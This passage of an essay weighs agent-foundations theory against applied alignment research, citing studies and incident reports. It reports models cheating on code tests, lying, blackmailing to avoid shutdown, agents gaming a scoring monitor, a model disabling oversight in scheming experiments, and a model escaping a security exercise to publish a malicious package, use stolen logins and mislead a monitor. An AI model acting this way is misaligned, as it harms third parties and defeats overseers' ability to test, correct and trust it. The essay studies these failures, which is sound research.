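Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, was partly persuaded by Altair but thought agents might turn out to be more like ecosystems or cities than like computation. Researchers who study such systems can prove some things about them, but often have to run simulations and see what happens. Sometimes they have little reason to look for a proof until someone observes a pattern. For example, biologists noticed that an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and others later derived this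 pattern from how blood vessels and similar networks branch.

### Humans and language models as test cases

The critic's most practical objection was that Altair already has agents to study. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can run cheap experiments on language models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AIs, which will probably be just as untidy. Researchers also need to know how far the systems they worry about behave like agents, and they don't.

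Altair replied that the critic had taken him too literally. By "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, not every comparison of his ideas with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. He told another commenter, who had compared the field to string theory, that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

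That removes much of the disagreement in principle, but a researcher who tests nothing for six years still risks spending most of that time on a definition that a week of testing would have ruled out. MacDermott and colleagues exposed a weakness in their measure of goal-directedness with only a small simulation.

The commenter who made the comparison with string theory asked for a prediction. Cole Wyeth, a mathematician who works on related questions, replied that he had predicted language models would imitate the ideal predictor that favours short programs reasonably well from examples in their prompt, without special training. He reported that they apparently do. He also mentioned a result by Peter Bloem, which he hadn't yet looked into, that training a model on data from random programs makes it better at predicting text.

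Wyeth called the evidence "very loose" and said the intuition behind it might belong to "learning foundations" rather than agent foundations. The evidence concerns prediction, which theorists already understood better than agency. A comparable success for agency would be a definition that predicted something surprising about what a model tries to do.

A participant in the discussion *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* pointed out that no test of behaviour can rule out an AI that is behaving well for now and plans to stop. Another participant agreed that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but thought many theorists wrongly conclude that we can learn almost nothing about it from today's systems. For instance, a language model may not have goals in the sense that a later AI will, but a theory of goals should still explain how the model completes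 a task.

### Does the field need empirical grounding?

Two short posts from June 2026 reject the compromise that agent foundations is worthwhile but needs more contact with experiments. According to the first, there are only two possibilities. If agency is like computation, future textbooks will present a self-contained set of concepts and proofs about it, and experiments will add nothing to them, just as building computers adds nothing to computability theory. If it isn't, there is no such field, and experimenters should work on whatever is left once people stop using the misleading name. The post compares agent foundations in this second case to a search in the early 1800s for a single explanation of the blue of the sky, the blue of a gemstone and blue as a symbol of death in German poetry.

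According to the second post, people who believe in the field and people who don't can agree that much of its current work is "bunk" and that some of it would be more valuable with experiments. Believers see failed attempts as normal at an early stage and are glad to let experimenters take the ones that don't belong in the field, while skeptics want to rescue the useful parts before abandoning the rest. Agreement on these points is therefore weak evidence of what someone thinks of the field.

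The argument is right about finished theories, since nobody would check a proof about Turing machines by building one. But agent foundations doesn't have a finished theory, and Altair says he is still working out which mathematical objects to study. Observations can help with that choice even if they never appear in a proof. The first post accepts that such work may be valuable but places it outside the field proper, so much of the dispute is about where to draw the field's boundary. A commenter objected that people want to use the theory for alignment, so it has to describe the agents that exist now. The post's author replied that it might be enough to understand some simpler and more powerful kind of agent, much as chemists can make useful materials without being able to analyse every molecule.

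## Whether applied researchers can make progress without true names

Wentworth's fourth premise is that nobody can count on applied researchers to make powerful AI safe before anyone finds a clean mathematical theory of agency, even if one exists. He accepts that people might stumble on a method that works. For example, ordinary training might happen to produce an AI with the right goals, a possibility he calls alignment by default. But people might also get it wrong by accident, and without a true name they might not find out until it was too late, because the failures he worries about look fine at first.

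Wentworth adds that there is plenty of evidence against such luck, because people have failed to solve similar problems by default, but he leaves that evidence for another post. Trial and error is a more serious alternative to his approach than luck, since most technology has improved that way.

### Engines before thermodynamics

In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a "test of time" award at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. As *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts, Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". He meant that researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but were very poorly understood.

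In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers have nearly always built things before theorists could explain them. Telescopes came before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, aeroplanes before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and computers before computer science. He thinks this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they matter in practice. If he is right, a good theory of agents is likely to come after people have built them.

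LeCun also thinks that insisting on theory can do harm. A neural network's error can have many local minima, and nobody could prove that training would reach a good one. He says researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years for this reason, even though the networks worked well in practice. He compares these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

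The steam engine is probably his best example. Thomas Newcomen built one in 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of what limits an engine's efficiency until 1824, long after James Watt's improvements. The computer is a much worse example, since Turing's theory of computation came first. Radio could support either side. It came decades before information theory, but physicists went looking for radio waves because James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted them.

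A critic named Gilbert, quoted in VentureBeat, replies that this kind of engineering relied on natural science whose basic mechanisms people already understood. Engineers can design a dam for a stream or a large river because the same theory covers both, but he thinks nobody has such a theory for large language models. He seems right about dams, but Newcomen and Watt built steam engines without a comparable theory of heat.

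How a technology fails matters more for alignment. An engine that doesn't work stops, leaks or bursts, so its owner knows something is wrong. A cipher that doesn't work looks the same as one that does, because a codebreaker who can read the messages has every reason to keep quiet. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* also compares cryptography before Shannon to alchemy, and the lack of theory caused problems in cryptography, as it did with AT&T's two-loop version of the one-time pad.

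Wentworth grants that people sometimes succeed without theory even when someone is trying to cheat them, as they did with nails and the one-time pad. But they also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often with disastrous results. He says it is rarely obvious which parts of a successful design are essential.

Rahimi wants less than Wentworth does. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agrees that alchemical methods are important because they fix immediate problems, and says that mathematics for its own sake won't help. He wants simple experiments and simple theorems about the small parts of a system, so that newcomers can learn what experts have worked out by intuition. Someone could agree with all of this and still see no need for a definition that holds up under unlimited optimisation.

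### One generation at a time

Applied researchers' methods have to work on the next AI system, not withstand unlimited optimisation pressure at the first attempt. If they work, that system can help people align the one after it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls alignment work "prosaic" if it assumes people will build powerful AI with techniques much like today's.

In the sixth essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith gives another reason to aim lower. An AI only has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it will meet, not in every one that anyone could describe. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although his friend has never had it. Engineers also sometimes get complicated things right on the first attempt that matters, as they did with the moon landing.

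He still thinks the central difficulty is what he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". A fully realistic test of whether an AI would disable its monitoring software has to give it a real opportunity to get away with it, and if the AI does disable the software, you may not get another try. You therefore have to train and test it in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. As AI improves, fewer situations are safe. An AI that is extremely good at hacking, for example, may be dangerous to run on almost any computer.

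Carlsmith's answer relies partly on running a great many experiments. A developer can put the same AI through a vast number of situations, change one detail at a time and see how each kind of training alters the results, whereas psychologists' experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics. Carlsmith hopes that people can use this data to build theories that predict what an AI will do.

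If applied researchers succeed, theory will have followed practice, as LeCun would expect. But their theories would have to hold in situations that nobody could safely test, which is close to Wentworth's second definition of a true name, a formulation that generalises as intended. Applied research and agent foundations may therefore differ more in their methods than in the kind of theory they ultimately need.

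### Leike's plan

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, sets out a more specific plan in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He writes that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but that people don't have to do it directly. Instead, they need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They will be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. If humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with the same ability can too.

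Such a model might decide that the problem requires true names and look for them itself. So the search may still be necessary under Leike's plan, but people may be able to leave it to a better researcher. They would still have to build that researcher, and recognise that it was trustworthy, before they had the results of the search.

Leike was much less optimistic in early 2025. Developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Leike now says the internal memo he wrote about his worries didn't age well. Later in the year, Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Some extra training data and prompts reduced "agentic misalignment", which includes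 blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to practically zero.

These audits would be misleading if a model behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. While working on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found that one set of training data was making the model much more aware of tests, and they removed it. The final model was both less aware and less misaligned, which we wouldn't expect if it had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect on the results, but that the effect is small compared with the progress in alignment. This is encouraging, although the evidence comes from one company's models, and he says he can't speak for the others.

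Some more pessimistic people agree about current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, accepts that most large language models are pretty well aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose one model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and its successor in one out of 2,000. If people give the successor ten times as many tasks, it will do harm five times as often, and each case may be worse if it has access to more important systems.

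Leike himself says that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read what the models write and understand what the models do. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising the score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. He considers this the hard part of alignment and says nobody has solved it. Wentworth's premise is mainly about this later stage, so the progress of 2025 doesn't refute it.

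### Ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of Leike's plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned teams of AI agents to correct ten failures in small language models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

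Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results before trying again.

For each benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closes:

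$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.85 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on any one of them. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, its geometric mean is 40 per cent, although its ordinary average is 57 per cent.

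Because the benchmarks are proxies, Chen and colleagues took precautions against Goodhart's law. They never showed the agents the test problems. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. They then tested successful methods on larger models, on a benchmark they hadn't told the agents about, and in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour.

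The agents found methods that helped with all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the audits improved in almost every case.

When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, as Goodhart's law predicts. But the result also suggests that a handful of imperfect proxies can do much better than one, at least under the optimisation pressure of around 150 attempts.

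Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. On all seven failures the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for the human methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of many noisy scores.

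A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by luck, but some disguised a forbidden plan or wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. They warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

Leike's plan depends on models aligning their successors. In a separate, small-scale trial of this idea, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

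This is a striking result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the Petri audit, so the 65 per cent isn't an independent check, as the hidden benchmarks were in the main experiment. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability tests. Nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

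The study is good evidence against premise 4 for failures that people can already measure, since a working definition was enough in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have nothing to optimise if a failure were so new or so rare that no benchmark existed. Other failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. If each attempt took three days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. Capabilities might improve faster than that, because they are easier to measure.

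### Researchers who all make the same mistakes

A reader of Leike's post argued that people can trust science, even though individual scientists often have poor judgement, because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. A field in which one model did most of the research would lose this protection, and better agents wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

If five reviewers each have a one-in-five chance of missing a certain flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it in about one of every 3,000 papers that contain it. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, all five will miss it in one of every five. Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times, but that helps only with accidental errors, not with shared ones.

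The reader added that people can't check only the parts of the research that require judgement, because every part requires it. Even routine programming involves deciding what to plot and which odd results to mention.

The August study shows signs of this. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents and monitored them for cheating. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic technique of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This convergence did no harm, because the agents were following the published literature and the technique worked. But if the literature had contained a shared mistake, the agents might well have repeated it.

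A mathematical proof would give some protection against errors of judgement, because anyone can check it without sharing the author's judgement. Someone would still have to judge whether the proof's definitions matched what people cared about, and if copies of one model did this, they could all make the same mistake.

### Failures that nobody tested for

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems. Each happened during a security exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but somebody had set up the exercise incorrectly, so the model could reach the internet.

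In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no permitted solution. One of the incidents happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. Wentworth's premise is a warning about this sort of delay.

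Anthropic also had trouble deciding what Mythos 5 believed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July the company had taken this more or less at face value. Anthropic now thinks it relied too much on what the model said. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its written reasoning would even have misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, which accepted that the attack was only a simulation.

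An accurate definition of "belief", and a way of applying it to a neural network, would have helped here. This case supports the aims of agent foundations better than most of the recent evidence does. But the researchers made progress with a rougher working definition, under which a model that was attacking because it thought the systems were imaginary should stop when given evidence that they were real. That was good enough to show that Anthropic's first account was too generous.

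Other parts of the assessment favour the applied researchers. The models stuck to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or sign of further goals. It had already seen milder forms of both problems, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Once it knew about the incidents, it could build a test that imitated them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models did harm only after saying that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

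People could recover from these incidents and learn from them, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. Carlsmith's problem begins when an AI can do something that nobody can recover from. Learning from failures may become less reliable before then, because developers who correct every failure they can see will eventually have a model with no visible failures, whether it has stopped misbehaving or only become harder to catch.

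### What counts as scheming

An AI that hid its real goals from its developers, which researchers call "scheming", would be especially hard to detect. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of the evidence for scheming is weak. They compare research on it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Researchers who taught apes to sign relied heavily on impressive anecdotes and didn't ask how often an interesting combination of signs would occur by chance. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long, but it only repeated a demand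 for an orange and had no grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something different, and that it could protect its goal by disabling an oversight mechanism. Some models did this, but they may have been either scheming or obeying a very insistent instruction. A control experiment without that instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

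A model may also be capable of something without having any tendency to do it. For example, it might be able to prevent its own shutdown when told to, but never do so otherwise. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to measure capability and tendency separately, use proper controls, consider more ordinary explanations and avoid describing models in human terms without good reason. They say they want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

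These are requests for better working definitions, not for true names. Terrace didn't need to define language mathematically to show that Nim wasn't using it. But Nim only wanted the orange and didn't care what Terrace concluded. A scheming AI would have a reason to pass the improved tests too, so better controls may be enough to correct false alarms but not to rule out scheming.

### How quickly the pressure grows

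Some of Wentworth's readers reject the idea that alignment must come either by default or through true names. One proposes that the need for true names depends on where the pressure on an AI to resist correction begins and how sharply it increases with the AI's capabilities, and that this is unknown. On this view, alignment happens by default if there is no such pressure. The faster the pressure grows, the better people's methods have to be at keeping systems correctable and detecting bad behaviour. They need true names only if the pressure is practically unlimited.

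Another reader describes the same scale as how strong developers' supervision has to be before a model does what they intended. This reader suggests placing people on the scale by asking what training method we need to get a model to tell us what it knows, including things we can't check. People who expect the simplest method to work are close to believing in alignment by default, while those who think we need a method that works in the worst possible case probably also think we need agent foundations.

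The outcome also depends on how much effort people put into safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination and significant investment in safety. If developers slowed down, each safety method would have to work across a smaller jump in capability, and there would be more time to notice its failures.

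The readers don't say how to measure their quantity, but applied research suggests some observations that would help:

| What to observe in successive models | Sign of slowly growing pressure | Sign of rapidly growing pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates on tests that nobody has trained against | They fall or stay level | They rise |
| Training data needed to correct a failure | About the same each time | Many times more each time |
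| Effect of further reinforcement learning | Corrections last | Failures return, and sooner in stronger models |
| Behaviour when researchers suppress awareness of being tested | Little change | It becomes much worse |
| Serious failures that people discover only after release | Fewer | More |

The evidence is limited and mixed. The drop from 80 to 30 per cent in Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident is encouraging, but Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so a comparison with it may exaggerate the trend. It is also encouraging that 2,400 examples nearly brought an early Opus 4.8 up to standard, but if each later generation needed ten times as many, the third later generation would need 2.4 million. Opus 4.5 became better behaved when it was less aware of tests, but that is a single model. The four incidents are discouraging because audits didn't predict any of them.

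The effect of further reinforcement learning is probably the most informative of these, and Chen and colleagues did not test it. Researchers could correct a failure in models of several sizes, then train them all on difficult tasks without any more alignment data. If the failure came back faster in the larger models, they would have a fairly direct measurement of the pressure and how it grows. They could do this with models too weak to be dangerous.

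Even a long run of good results would not settle the level of capability at which the pressure begins, which is part of the first reader's quantity. That level may be higher than any model has yet reached. Ten generations of models that are easy to correct would be strong evidence about a slightly more capable eleventh, but much weaker evidence about a model that could, for the first time, see how to escape correction and expect to succeed. To be confident about that model, people would need some reason to expect it to behave like the earlier ones.
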